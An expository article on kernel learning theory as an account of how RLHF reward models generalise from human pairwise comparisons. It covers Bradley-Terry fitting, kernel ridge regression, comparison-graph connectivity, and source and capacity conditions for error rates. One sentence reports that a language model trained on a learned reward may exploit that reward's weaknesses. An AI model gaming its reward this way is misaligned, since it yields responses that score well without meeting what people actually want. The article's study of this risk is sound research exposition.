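# Spectral regularisation in kernel spaces as a theory of how reward models generalise from limited human comparisons

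## How reward models are fitted and what a kernel estimator is

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find that response. Developers of language models fit it to records of human choices between pairs of responses. They then use it in place of the humans, either to train a language model towards high-scoring responses or to pick the best of several candidates. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. At its core is an old statistical problem, estimating an unknown function from a limited number of noisy observations. For one family of methods, kernel estimators, statisticians have worked out how fast the error shrinks as observations accumulate. The question is what those results imply about how large a reward model's error is after fitting to n human choices, and on which responses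 it occurs.

### From a human choice to a loss function

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives three reasons for a further stage: written demonstrations are expensive, qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to imitate, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. Comparing is also easier than grading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rater who could not choose between a mark of 7.3 and one of 8.1 but may still be confident about which of two responses is safer.

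A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models, the prompt was a question about who is president of South Africa. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The record doesn't include how strong the preference was or the reason for it, which could have been the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

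To get from such records to a function, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Write x for a prompt together with one response, x′ for the same prompt with the other response, and f* for the true reward. The model assumes that

P(a person prefers x to x′) = σ(f*(x) − f*(x′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

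The function σ is the logistic function. It gives a probability of one half when the rewards are equal, 73 per cent when they differ by 1 and 88 per cent when they differ by 2. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about annotators behind this formula: every response has a fixed utility, each annotator perceives it through a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. A Gaussian difference would give Thurstone's model instead.

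Fitting then means looking for the function f under which the recorded choices are most probable. That is the same as minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + e^(−(f(x) − f(x′)))),

with x the preferred response. This is the logistic loss. A fitted gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, no gap at all costs 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13.

The data are too sparse to estimate f without some restriction on it. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard built from more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model. That is enough to estimate a separate score for each model. A typical reward-modelling dataset has N responses and N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared only once, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The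 reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it has to carry information from one response to another through some description that they share.

The language model supplies the description as a vector of numbers computed from the prompt and response. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of these numbers, and its weights are fitted by ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two vectors. In practice, developers often train the whole network on the comparisons, so the description changes along with the weights. Kernel theory in its exact form covers the fixed description, and whether it also covers the trained network is an empirical question.

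### Kernels, starting from two numbers

Suppose that two numbers describe a response: its accuracy a and its length b, both measured as deviations from the average. The vector φ(x) = (a, b) is the feature vector of the response, and φ is the feature map. A linear reward has the form f(x) = w₁a + w₂b. The linear kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors,

k(x, x′) = aa′ + bb′,

and it works as a measure of similarity, positive for two responses that depart from the average in the same direction and negative for two that depart in opposite directions. The norm of f, written ‖f‖, is the length of its weight vector. With weights 3 and 4 the norm is 5, and two responses whose descriptions lie one unit apart can then differ in reward by at most 5. A small norm means a flat reward and a large norm permits a steep one.

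The same construction works with more than two features, even infinitely many. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, define a kernel as any symmetric function k(x, x′) for which the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, for any inputs xᵢ and coefficients cᵢ. Every kernel is an inner product of feature vectors in some Hilbert space, which Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, describes as "essentially a Euclidean space with potentially infinite dimension". The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, consists of all weighted sums of the functions k(·, xᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. Its defining property is that f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(·, x), just as the linear reward above is the inner product of (w₁, w₂) with (a, b). It follows that |f(x) − f(x′)|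 is at most ‖f‖ times the distance between the feature vectors of x and x′, so the norm still measures how rough f is.

Each kernel has exactly one RKHS, so the choice of kernel determines which reward functions count as smooth. For vector inputs, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h²) equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its RKHS contains only infinitely differentiable functions. Matérn kernels allow less smooth functions. Their RKHS norm is comparable to the combined size of a function's derivatives up to a chosen order, and the function need not be smooth beyond that order. Other kernels compare texts directly by the substrings they share.

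The kernel fixes the features φ(x), but how much they vary depends on the distribution of the data. The covariance operator C is the average of the outer product φ(x) ⊗ φ(x) over that distribution. In the two-number example, it is a 2 × 2 matrix holding the averages of a², ab and b². If accuracy and length are uncorrelated, a² averages 1, and b² averages only 0.01 because nearly all the responses are about equally long, then the eigenvalues of C are 1 and 0.01. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared spread of the data along one direction, so a small eigenvalue means there is little evidence about that direction. With 100 scored responses and noise of variance 1 in the scores, least squares estimates the accuracy weight with a standard error of about 0.1 and the length weight with a standard error of about 1. In an infinite-dimensional RKHS, C has infinitely many eigenvalues that shrink towards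 zero, so there are always directions about which n observations provide almost no information.

### Kernel ridge regression

The basic kernel estimator is easiest to see when people give scores instead of choices. Let yᵢ be the score of response xᵢ, equal to f*(xᵢ) plus noise. Kernel ridge regression picks the function in the RKHS that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The search runs over a possibly infinite-dimensional space, yet the answer is a finite formula. Any part of f orthogonal to the functions k(·, x₁), …, k(·, xₙ) leaves the values at the training points unchanged and only adds to the norm, so the minimiser has no such part. What remains is linear algebra:

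f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y.

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training responses, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between the new response and each training response, I is the identity matrix and y is the vector of scores. The fitted reward of a new response is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training responses. With the Gaussian kernel, a response unlike anything in the data has similarities close to zero, so it gets a score close to zero however good it is. With the linear kernel, the same response gets the value of the fitted straight line at that distance.

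The regularisation strength λ controls how heavily the fit penalises roughness. In the two-number example, λ = 0.1 multiplies the least-squares weight on accuracy by 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and the weight on length by 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or 0.09. The standard error of the length weight drops from 1 to 0.09, but if people do care about length, the fitted reward loses 91 per cent of that effect. As λ goes to zero, the estimator passes through every noisy score, provided the kernel is flexible enough. As λ grows, the fitted reward shrinks towards zero.

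A standard bound, which Marteau-Ferey, Ostrovskii and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Least-Squares*, take as their starting point, shows the same trade in general. For losses of bounded slope, the logistic loss among them, the error is at most of the order of

B²/(λn) + λ‖f*‖²,

where B bounds the slope. The first term comes from noise and falls as λ rises; the second is the bias that λ introduces. Setting λ proportional to 1/√n balances them and gives an error of order 1/√n, so that a hundred times as many observations buy a tenfold reduction. This is the slow rate. It requires little more than an f* of finite norm, and the faster rates all come from assuming more.

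### What counts as error, and why a rate needs assumptions

The risk of a function is its expected loss on a new observation from the distribution that produced the training data. Excess risk is the risk of the fitted function minus the lowest risk that any function in the RKHS can reach. The subtraction removes the contribution of unpredictable noise. If f* belongs to the RKHS, the excess risk under squared loss is the average of (f̂(x) − f*(x))². Under the logistic loss, it measures how far the fitted choice probabilities are from the true ones.

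Both are averages over the training distribution, which is a serious limitation for reward models. A reward that is off by 10 on one response in ten thousand and perfect elsewhere has a mean squared error of 0.01. If the reward for that response is too high, a search for the highest-scoring response is liable to select it. Liu and colleagues note that a language model trained on a learned reward may exploit the reward's weaknesses, which is why developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model they started with.

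Marteau-Ferey and colleagues call a model well-specified when some function in the RKHS attains the lowest risk. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because under squared loss a finite-dimensional space always contains such a function, as Caponnetto and De Vito point out in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*. The two-number reward is well-specified even if people also care about politeness. Its excess risk can go to zero while the fitted reward converges to the best reward that ignores politeness, so excess risk does not include the error from leaving politeness out.

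No method can guarantee a convergence rate on every problem. Suppose there are k unrelated prompts with two responses each, and a separate fair coin toss decides which response to each prompt is truly better. The data are n comparisons drawn at random, with no noise in the labels. On a prompt missing from the data, any method has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Its expected error rate is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/k)ⁿ, and for some fixed assignment of winners the expected error must be at least that high. With a million prompts and 10,000 comparisons, this bound is 49.5 per cent, and k can be arbitrarily large. Such "no free lunch" results still allow methods that eventually converge to the best possible risk on every problem. But as Caponnetto and De Vito explain, no single rate can hold for all problems in an infinite-dimensional space.

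A rate is therefore always defined for a stated class of problems. The minimax rate is the fastest decay of worst-case error over the class that any estimator can achieve. Proving it requires showing that some estimator reaches the rate on every problem in the class, and that every estimator has some problem on which it does no better. Caponnetto and De Vito note that the worst problem may change with n, so the error on any single fixed problem could fall faster.

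The classical example assumes only that f* has s square-integrable derivatives and that the inputs fill a region of d dimensions. The minimax rate for the squared error is then n^(−2s/(2s+d)), and Kanagawa and colleagues show how kernel ridge regression attains it with a suitable λ, even when f* is too rough to belong to the RKHS. With s = 2, halving the error takes 2.8 times the data when d = 2, but 2^1025 times the data when d = 4,096, the length of a LLaMA 7B vector. This kind of smoothness therefore cannot explain why reward models work. If they do generalise from a few hundred thousand comparisons, either real responses occupy far fewer directions than their vectors have entries, or the reward depends mostly on the directions in which responses vary a lot. Both conditions can be stated exactly using the eigenvalues of C.

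### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f*, f̂ | the true reward and the fitted reward |
| n | number of comparisons, or of scored responses where scores replace choices |
| λ | regularisation strength |
| α | capacity: a larger α means faster eigenvalue decay and an easier problem |
| r | source: a larger r means that f* is smoother relative to the kernel and the data |
| d | input dimension, the count of numbers that describe a response |
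| s | smoothness, the count of derivatives that f* has |
| m | margin exponent, between 0 and 1, in a bound on how often the best response only narrowly beats its rivals |

The letters α and r follow Marteau-Ferey and colleagues. Other papers assign letters differently, so their definitions are worth checking first. Caponnetto and De Vito write b for α, c for 2r + 1 and ℓ for n. In Kanagawa and colleagues, α is the smoothness of a Matérn kernel, β that of the target, and s the order of derivatives in the RKHS. Sun and colleagues also use β for smoothness, but their α is a regularity constant for the choice probabilities. *Optimal Rates of Kernel Ridge Regression under Source Condition in Large Dimensions* (2024) uses s for the source condition, while in *Optimal Rates for Regularization Operators in Learning Theory* s is tied to the effective dimension, the number of directions an estimator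 fits at a given λ.

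## What comparisons reveal about a reward

The eigenvalues of C describe how much single responses vary, but comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Comparisons therefore cannot identify some parts of f*, and how well the rest can be estimated depends on a different covariance operator.

### A kernel on pairs

In an RKHS, f(x) is the inner product of f with φ(x), so f(x) − f(x′) is the inner product of f with φ(x) − φ(x′). The feature vector of a pair is thus the difference between two feature vectors, and the kernel between two pairs is the inner product of two such differences:

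k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁′, x₂′) − k(x₁, x₂′) − k(x₁′, x₂).

This is the difference kernel, which Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) call the dueling kernel in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*. If each response is described by its accuracy a and length b, the kernel equals (a₁ − a₁′)(a₂ − a₂′) + (b₁ − b₁′)(b₂ − b₂′). Two pairs are similar if the first response exceeds the second in the same respects in both pairs, and swapping the responses within one pair flips the kernel's sign.

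Learning a reward from comparisons now amounts to learning one function on pairs, h(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′). The argument that gave kernel ridge regression its finite formula still applies when the logistic loss replaces the squared loss. The fitted reward has the form

f̂(x) = Σ θᵢ (k(x, xᵢ) − k(x, xᵢ′)),

with one coefficient θᵢ per comparison. If xᵢ is the preferred response, θᵢ is positive, and the comparison raises the reward of responses similar to xᵢ and lowers that of responses similar to xᵢ′. The logistic loss has no closed formula for the coefficients, so a computer finds them by iteration.

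Ying and Zhou (2015), in *Online Pairwise Learning Algorithms with Kernels*, prove that h and f have the same norm once constant functions are set aside, so penalising the roughness of h is the same as penalising the roughness of f. Constants need separate treatment because adding 3 to every reward leaves the differences unchanged, so no comparison could distinguish f from f + 3. The Gaussian kernel's RKHS contains no constant function except zero, so choosing that kernel ensures that each h corresponds to exactly one f.

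### Terms that depend on the prompt alone

Ying and Zhou allow any two items to form a pair, but reward-modelling data pair only responses to the same prompt, which leaves much more than an additive constant undetermined. For any function g of the prompt, the rewards f and f + g imply the same probability for every such comparison. Suppose a good and a bad poem have true rewards of 4 and 3, while a good and a bad answer to a medical question have 9 and 8. The comparisons give evidence only of the gap of 1 within each pair. A reward that ranks both medical answers below both poems can fit them equally well.

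Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, fix the overall level of a prompt's rewards by convention, requiring the rewards of all its responses to sum to zero. A norm penalty instead selects the smallest-norm function among all those with the same reward gaps between responses to each prompt. Neither choice affects which response to a given prompt scores highest, but the choice matters to a developer who discards every answer below a fixed score, or who reads a higher average score on one set of prompts as better performance. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes the same limitation for whole domains, since data without comparisons between two domains give no basis for comparing their utilities.

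Judgements about single responses can supply information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each response has its own mean reward and Gaussian spread. Preferences alone cannot determine even the scale of the rewards, because doubling every mean and spread leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. Two anchors, each giving the probability that a response's utility exceeds some threshold, determine both the mean and the spread. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the scale problem because the logistic function fixes the size of the noise.

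### Only variation within a prompt counts

The covariance operator for comparisons, C_Δ, is the average outer product of φ(x) − φ(x′) with itself. Write φ̄ for the average feature vector of responses to a prompt, so that φ(x) = φ̄ + e and φ(x′) = φ̄ + e′. The prompt's average cancels in the difference, which leaves e − e′. If the two responses are independent draws for the same prompt, then e and e′ are independent with mean zero, the cross terms average to zero, and

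C_Δ = 2C_w,

where C_w is the within-prompt covariance, averaged over prompts. The operator for single responses is C = C_w + C_b, where C_b is the average outer product of φ̄ with itself. C_b contains all the variation between prompts, and none of it enters C_Δ. The factor of 2 is no gain in information, because the difference between two equally noisy scores also has twice the noise variance.

Since C_Δ = 2C − 2C_b and C_b is non-negative in every direction, the differences have at most twice the spread of single responses in each direction. The j-th largest eigenvalue of C_Δ is therefore at most twice the j-th largest eigenvalue of C, so if the eigenvalues of C fall like j^(−α), those of C_Δ fall at least as fast. Dependence between the two responses changes only the constant. When a developer makes the second response by editing the first, e and e′ are positively correlated and C_Δ shrinks.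 If they are negatively correlated, the factor can exceed 2 but not 4.

Kayal and colleagues state that the eigenvalues of the difference kernel are exactly twice those of the original kernel, which is true only if the average feature vector is zero and pairs may combine any two items. With a non-zero average and no prompts, C_b is a single outer product. Removing it shifts the eigenvalues by at most one place in their sequence, so they decay at the same rate and Kayal and colleagues' use of the result is still valid. With many prompts, C_b can have many directions, and removing it can change the rate of decay.

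The target may lie in a weaker direction of C_Δ than of C, so faster decay does not necessarily make the problem easier. In the example where accuracy has mean square 1 and length has 0.01, suppose that one language model writes both responses, and that it gets easy prompts right both times and hard prompts wrong both times. Accuracy then varies mostly between prompts, with a within-prompt variance of, say, 0.005, while all the variation in length is within prompts. The eigenvalues of C_Δ are then 0.01 for accuracy and 0.02 for length, which reverses their order. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 keeps 91 per cent of the accuracy weight when fitted to scores. When fitted to score differences, it keeps only 9 per cent of the accuracy weight and 17 per cent of the length weight. A reward that is smooth relative to C can therefore be rough relative to C_Δ, so any source condition for comparison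 data has to refer to C_Δ.

Kayal and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to find a near-optimal item is of the same order as the number of scored observations needed. Their algorithm chooses each new pair where its uncertainty is greatest, and their setting has no prompts. Developers usually fit reward models to a fixed dataset, so the result depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

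### The comparison graph

The role of coverage is clearest without any shared features. Let the kernel be 1 between a response and itself and 0 between different responses, so that each response has its own free score. Draw every response as a point and join two points if someone compared them, with a weight wᵢⱼ equal to the fraction of all comparisons that involve this pair. This is the comparison graph, and C_Δ is its Laplacian L. The off-diagonal entries of L are −wᵢⱼ, and each diagonal entry is the total weight at that point. For a vector θ of scores,

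θᵀLθ = Σ wᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ)²,

with the sum over pairs, which is the average squared gap among the comparisons in the data.

The smallest eigenvalue of L is 0 and belongs to the constant vector. The second-smallest, μ₂, is positive exactly when the graph is connected. If the graph splits into two disconnected parts, μ₂ is 0, because raising every score in one part by the same amount changes no gap in the data. With n comparisons, the estimated scores have a variance of order 1/(nμⱼ) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μⱼ, so when μ₂ is small, the error along its eigenvector dominates the total. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derived minimax bounds from the Laplacian and used them to guide the choice of pairs to compare. Luo and colleagues assume that μ₂ stays above a positive constant, which appears in the denominator of their error bound.

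Suppose four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have nearly equal rewards, and people make 1,000 comparisons between them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, k comparisons of one pair give an estimate of its reward gap with a variance of about 4/k. If people compare only A with B, B with C and C with D, the variance of the estimated gap between A and D is the sum of the variances for those three pairs.

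| Comparisons | μ₂ | Standard error of the A–B gap | Standard error of the A–D gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 167 for each of the six pairs | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| A–B 450, B–C 100, C–D 450 | 0.089 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| A–B 495, B–C 10, C–D 495 | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| A–B 500, B–C none, C–D 500 | 0 | 0.09 | unbounded |

Every row has the same number of comparisons. As the link between B and C weakens, the estimate of the A–B gap stays precise, but the estimate of the A–D gap becomes useless. The ordinary training objective barely reflects this problem. Suppose that in the third row the fit places A and B too high by 1 relative to C and D. Four of the six possible gaps are then wrong by 1, yet the mean squared error over the training comparisons is only 0.01. More generally, Luo and colleagues point out that a small excess risk does not guarantee an accurate reward unless the dataset has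 enough coverage.

The variances in this chain add up like electrical resistances in series. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) extends the idea to any graph. Its error bound for a pair of points has two terms. One depends on the effective resistance between the points when each edge is treated as a resistor, and the other depends on μ₂, the second eigenvalue of the whole graph. The Cheeger constant is a related measure that is small if few comparisons cross some division of the graph into two large groups. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that either this constant or μ₂, together with the largest number of comparisons at any point, can bound the error of every score at once.

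Counting comparisons can still overstate the strength of a link. If C beats B almost every time, each result adds little information about the size of the gap. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) therefore replaces μ₂ with the corresponding eigenvalue of a matrix that reflects both the graph and the differences in quality. With very few comparisons, a finite estimate may not exist. If B and C are equally good and only two comparisons connect them, there is a 50 per cent chance that the same response wins both. If one does, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows. A finite estimate requires a chain of wins from every response to every other, which *ResponseRank* calls strong connectivity. A norm penalty keeps the estimate finite by shrinking the gap towards zero, so the fitted reward rates the two groups as about equal when the data contain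 almost no evidence either way.

### Connectivity when responses share features

The comparison graph of a real reward-modelling dataset is always disconnected, because no comparison involves responses to different prompts. In the typical dataset that Sun and colleagues describe, each response is compared once, so the graph consists entirely of isolated edges. Shared features have to connect these edges, so a useful measure of coverage must account for the class of functions the developer fits.

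Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose such a measure. For two candidate rewards f and g, let u = f − g. The connectivity of the training comparisons is the smallest value, over all f and g in the class, of

average of (u(x) − u(x′))² over training comparisons ÷ average within-prompt variance of u over test responses.

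Low connectivity means that two candidate rewards nearly agree on every training comparison but disagree on the test responses. For m responses to one prompt, each with a free score and equally likely in the test, connectivity equals mμ₂, which is 2.67 for the first row of the table above and 0.04 for the third. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of C_Δ after rescaling so that the test responses have unit spread in every direction. Adding functions to the class cannot raise connectivity, so if it is poor for linear rewards, it is at least as poor for any class that contains them.

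Provided that f* is in the class and all rewards are bounded, Pukdee and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the fitted gaps on test pairs is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(complexity of the class + 1/√n) ÷ connectivity.

A fitted reward orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the true gap. For any k, the share of test pairs ordered correctly is therefore at least the share with a true gap of k or more, minus a term proportional to the bound above divided by k². Wider gaps and better connectivity both raise this lower bound.

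Their synthetic experiments, with 16 items and a known reward, firmly support half of this account. They varied how the rejected responses were drawn, from mostly low-scoring to mostly high-scoring. Connectivity was 3.97 when the draw was nearly uniform and 0.006 when it most strongly favoured high-scoring responses. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This is expected of a worst-case measure, because the true reward may not use the direction with the least coverage. Choosing pairs to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the gaps were already wide.

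For the test on real preferences, they fitted four linear rewards to frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following prompts. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are averages over five runs.

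| Training data | Average fitted gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2 |

SHP has the narrowest gaps but gives higher accuracy than the two datasets that emphasise safety, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its better connectivity. UltraFeedback gives higher accuracy than SHP despite lower connectivity, which they attribute to its wider gaps. The explanation is plausible, but with only four datasets and two explanatory quantities, many others could fit. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and slightly higher accuracy. Accuracy here is agreement with the Skywork model, which may differ from human judgement.

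The connectivity figures are also puzzlingly small. Under the version of the definition that applies to this test, connectivity equals 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution. UltraFeedback's own training pairs should come close to that, but their reported value is about 0.0009. The smallest eigenvalue among thousands of directions is sensitive to sampling error and, without the rescaling, to the units of the features. The figures are safer to use for ranking datasets than for calculating the error bound.

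A common way of collecting data can make the comparison graph less connected. Some developers generate N responses and pair the best with another independent response, or with the worst of the N. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that, as N grows, pairing with an independent response turns the graph into a star around the best response, while pairing with the worst reduces it to a single edge between the best and worst. Comparisons among middling responses become rare, although a reward model in use will often have to rank such responses.

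### Independent comparisons and pairs built from scores

In the bounds above, n is the number of independent comparisons, each with its own pair of responses and human judgement. Kernel ranking theory often starts from n scored items and forms all n(n − 1)/2 pairs from them. A thousand items yield 499,500 pairs. Each item belongs to 999 of them, so one unusually noisy score distorts all of those pairs.

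Under squared loss, the extra pairs add nothing at all. For any numbers u₁, …, uₙ with average ū,

Σ (uᵢ − uⱼ)² over all pairs = n Σ (uᵢ − ū)².

With uᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ), the left side is the total error in the score differences, and the right side is n times the total error in the scores after fitting a free constant. The 499,500 differences therefore give the same estimate as the 1,000 scores.

For other losses, *Pairwise Ranking with Gaussian Kernels* (Lei and Shi, 2023) treats the average loss over pairs as a U-statistic, which is an average of a function of two observations over all pairs in a sample. Hoeffding's decomposition splits the average loss into two parts. The first is a sum of n independent terms, each giving the average effect of one item, and it fluctuates by order 1/√n. The second has mean zero once either item is known, and for a fixed function it is only of order 1/n. The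 number of items therefore determines the error, and treating the pairs as independent would greatly overstate the precision.

Lei and Shi's learning rates also show the value of the difference kernel. Under squared loss, they obtain an excess risk of order n^(−s/(s+d)), up to logarithmic factors, for a target of smoothness s on items that fill d dimensions. This is the classical rate for a problem with 2d inputs. Their kernel allows any function that changes sign when the two items are swapped, including functions that no single reward could produce. The difference kernel restricts the search to f(x) − f(x′), so the unknown is a function of d inputs, for which the classical rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)). For s = 2 and d = 2, halving the squared error at this rate takes 2.8 times the data instead of 4 times.

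Some preference datasets fall between independent comparisons and fully paired scores. If an annotator ranks five responses to a prompt, the ranking yields ten comparisons that share responses and come from a single judgement. A dataset of 100,000 such comparisons contains only 10,000 independent rankings, so 10,000 is the safer value of n in a rate.

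## Source and capacity conditions and the best possible rate

The bound B²/(λn) + λ‖f*‖² gives only the slow rate because both of its terms assume the worst case. The noise term allows the data to vary in as many directions as a bounded kernel permits, and the capacity condition limits this variation. The bias term allows f* to depend mainly on the directions that ridge regression shrinks most, and the source condition limits this dependence. Both conditions refer to the eigenvalues of C. The argument is simplest for scored responses under squared loss. For comparisons, C_Δ replaces C, and binary labels need a separate treatment.

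### Capacity: how many directions the estimator fits

Write μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … for the eigenvalues of C, now counted from the largest, and u₁, u₂, … for the matching directions in the RKHS, each with norm 1. Ridge regression keeps a fraction μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ) of the least-squares weight in direction j. The effective dimension, also known as the degrees of freedom, is the sum of these fractions:

df(λ) = Σ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ) = Tr(C(C + λI)⁻¹).

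A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if its eigenvalue is far above λ, and almost nothing if its eigenvalue is far below λ. In the example where accuracy has eigenvalue 1 and length has eigenvalue 0.01, df(λ) is 1.0 at λ = 0.1 and 1.9 at λ = 0.001.

The capacity condition requires constants Q and α such that

df(λ) ≤ Qλ^(−1/α) for every λ > 0.

The capacity condition holds if the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as j^(−α) with α > 1. For eigenvalues of exactly 1/j², so that α = 2, df(λ) is about 15 at λ = 0.01 and 157 at λ = 0.0001, so reducing λ by a factor of 100 admits about ten times as many directions. In *Optimal rates for the regularized learning algorithms under general source condition*, Rastogi and Sampath (2016) use a general bound that gives 20 and 200 here. Its constant is proportional to α/(α − 1), which grows without limit as α approaches 1. Every bounded kernel satisfies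 the condition with α = 1, because its eigenvalues have a finite sum. For the same reason, they cannot decay exactly like 1/j, whose sum is infinite. Meunier, Shen and colleagues (2024) say in *Optimal Rates for Vector-Valued Spectral Regularization Learning Algorithms* that earlier work had missed this.

Under squared loss, capacity is an assumption about the inputs alone, as *Beyond Tikhonov* (Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi, 2021) stresses. Two groups of raters with opposite tastes who score the same responses therefore have the same α. Changing the kernel, or adding poems to a dataset of medical answers, may change α. *Optimal Learning Rates for Kernel Ridge Regression with a Fourier Capacity Condition* (Talwai and Simchi-Levi, 2022) replaces the capacity assumption with one about the kernel's Fourier spectrum, because the eigenvalues depend on a data distribution that is usually unknown. The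 distribution still enters through the eigenfunctions of C.

Suppose the functions in a Matérn kernel's RKHS have t square-integrable derivatives, and the responses fill a d-dimensional region with a density that stays between two positive constants. The eigenvalues then decay like j^(−2t/d) (Fischer and Steinwart, 2017, *Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms*), so α = 2t/d. If the kernel is exactly as smooth as the target, t = s and α = 2s/d. The RKHS exists only for t > d/2, so α always exceeds 1. But if responses filled all 4,096 dimensions of a LLaMA 7B vector, α = 2 would require functions with 4,096 derivatives.

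Even fast eigenvalue decay can be irrelevant at realistic sample sizes. *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (Scetbon and Harchaoui, 2020) studies kernels that depend only on the inner product of two unit vectors, with the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials, and all those of the same degree share an eigenvalue. For some of these kernels, the eigenvalue falls geometrically from one degree to the next. In 4,096 dimensions, however, there is one eigenfunction of degree 0, 4,096 of degree 1 and 8,390,655 of degree 2. The degree-2 eigenvalue therefore repeats more than eight million times in the ordered list, and a dataset of a few hundred thousand scores is too small to reach the drop that follows. Real responses are not spread evenly over a sphere, and their eigenvalues may fall much sooner, so df(λ) computed on the actual responses, at the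 λ in use, is more informative than the kernel's theoretical α.

### Source: whether people value what varies

The source condition requires

f* = C^r v, for some v in the RKHS with norm R.

If f* = Σ wⱼuⱼ, the source condition means that Σ wⱼ²/μⱼ^(2r) is finite and equal to R². At r = 0 it only requires f* to belong to the RKHS. A larger r requires the weights to shrink faster as the eigenvalues shrink. For instance, with eigenvalues of 1/j² and r = 1/2, Σ j²wⱼ² must be finite. In the Matérn case, Marteau-Ferey and colleagues interpret the condition to mean that f* has about (1 + 2r)t derivatives.

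For rewards, a large r means that people mostly care about the ways in which responses differ a lot. The problem is easy if raters reward relevance and some answers address the question while many others miss it. It is harder if nearly all the answers are relevant and raters care about a slight difference in tone. With finitely many directions, the condition holds for every r, so it restricts the reward only through the size of R. A reward that counts only accuracy, with weight 1, has R = 1 for every r. One that counts only length has R = 1 at r = 0, R = 10 at r = 1/2 and R = 100 at r = 1.

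Work on learning from preferences often assumes no more than r = 0. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) assumes that the utility function belongs to a known RKHS. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) makes the same assumption about the value of actions, and uses the eigenvalue decay of Matérn kernels to measure how hard the problem is. Assuming only that the target belongs to the RKHS is safer than assuming a positive r, but it loses the faster rates that come from a smooth target.

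### A reward that depends on a rare feature

Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a dangerous instruction, which lowers the true reward by 5. Let the description include an entry that is uncorrelated with the other entries and equals 1 for these responses and 0 for all others. This entry's eigenvalue is about 0.0001.

This feature has little effect on the capacity condition. At λ = 0.001 it adds 0.09 to the effective dimension, and it can never add more than 1. The source condition still holds, but at r = 1/2 the feature contributes 25/0.0001 = 250,000 to R², so R is at least 500. Ridge regression with λ = 0.001 keeps 9 per cent of the weight, so the fitted penalty for a dangerous instruction is 0.45 instead of 5. This adds only 0.002 to the mean squared error, but a dangerous answer that is better than a safe one by 1 in other respects would get the higher score.

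More data helps only slowly. A sample of 10,000 random responses has a 37 per cent chance of containing no dangerous instructions, in which case no method can learn the penalty from the data. With a million responses and noise of variance 1, least squares would estimate the penalty with a standard error of about 0.1. But if the other eigenvalues are 1/j² and r = 0, the λ that gives the best rate for the average error is of order n^(−2/3), or 0.0001. Ridge regression at that λ still removes half the penalty, because λ is chosen to suit the average error, which this feature hardly affects.

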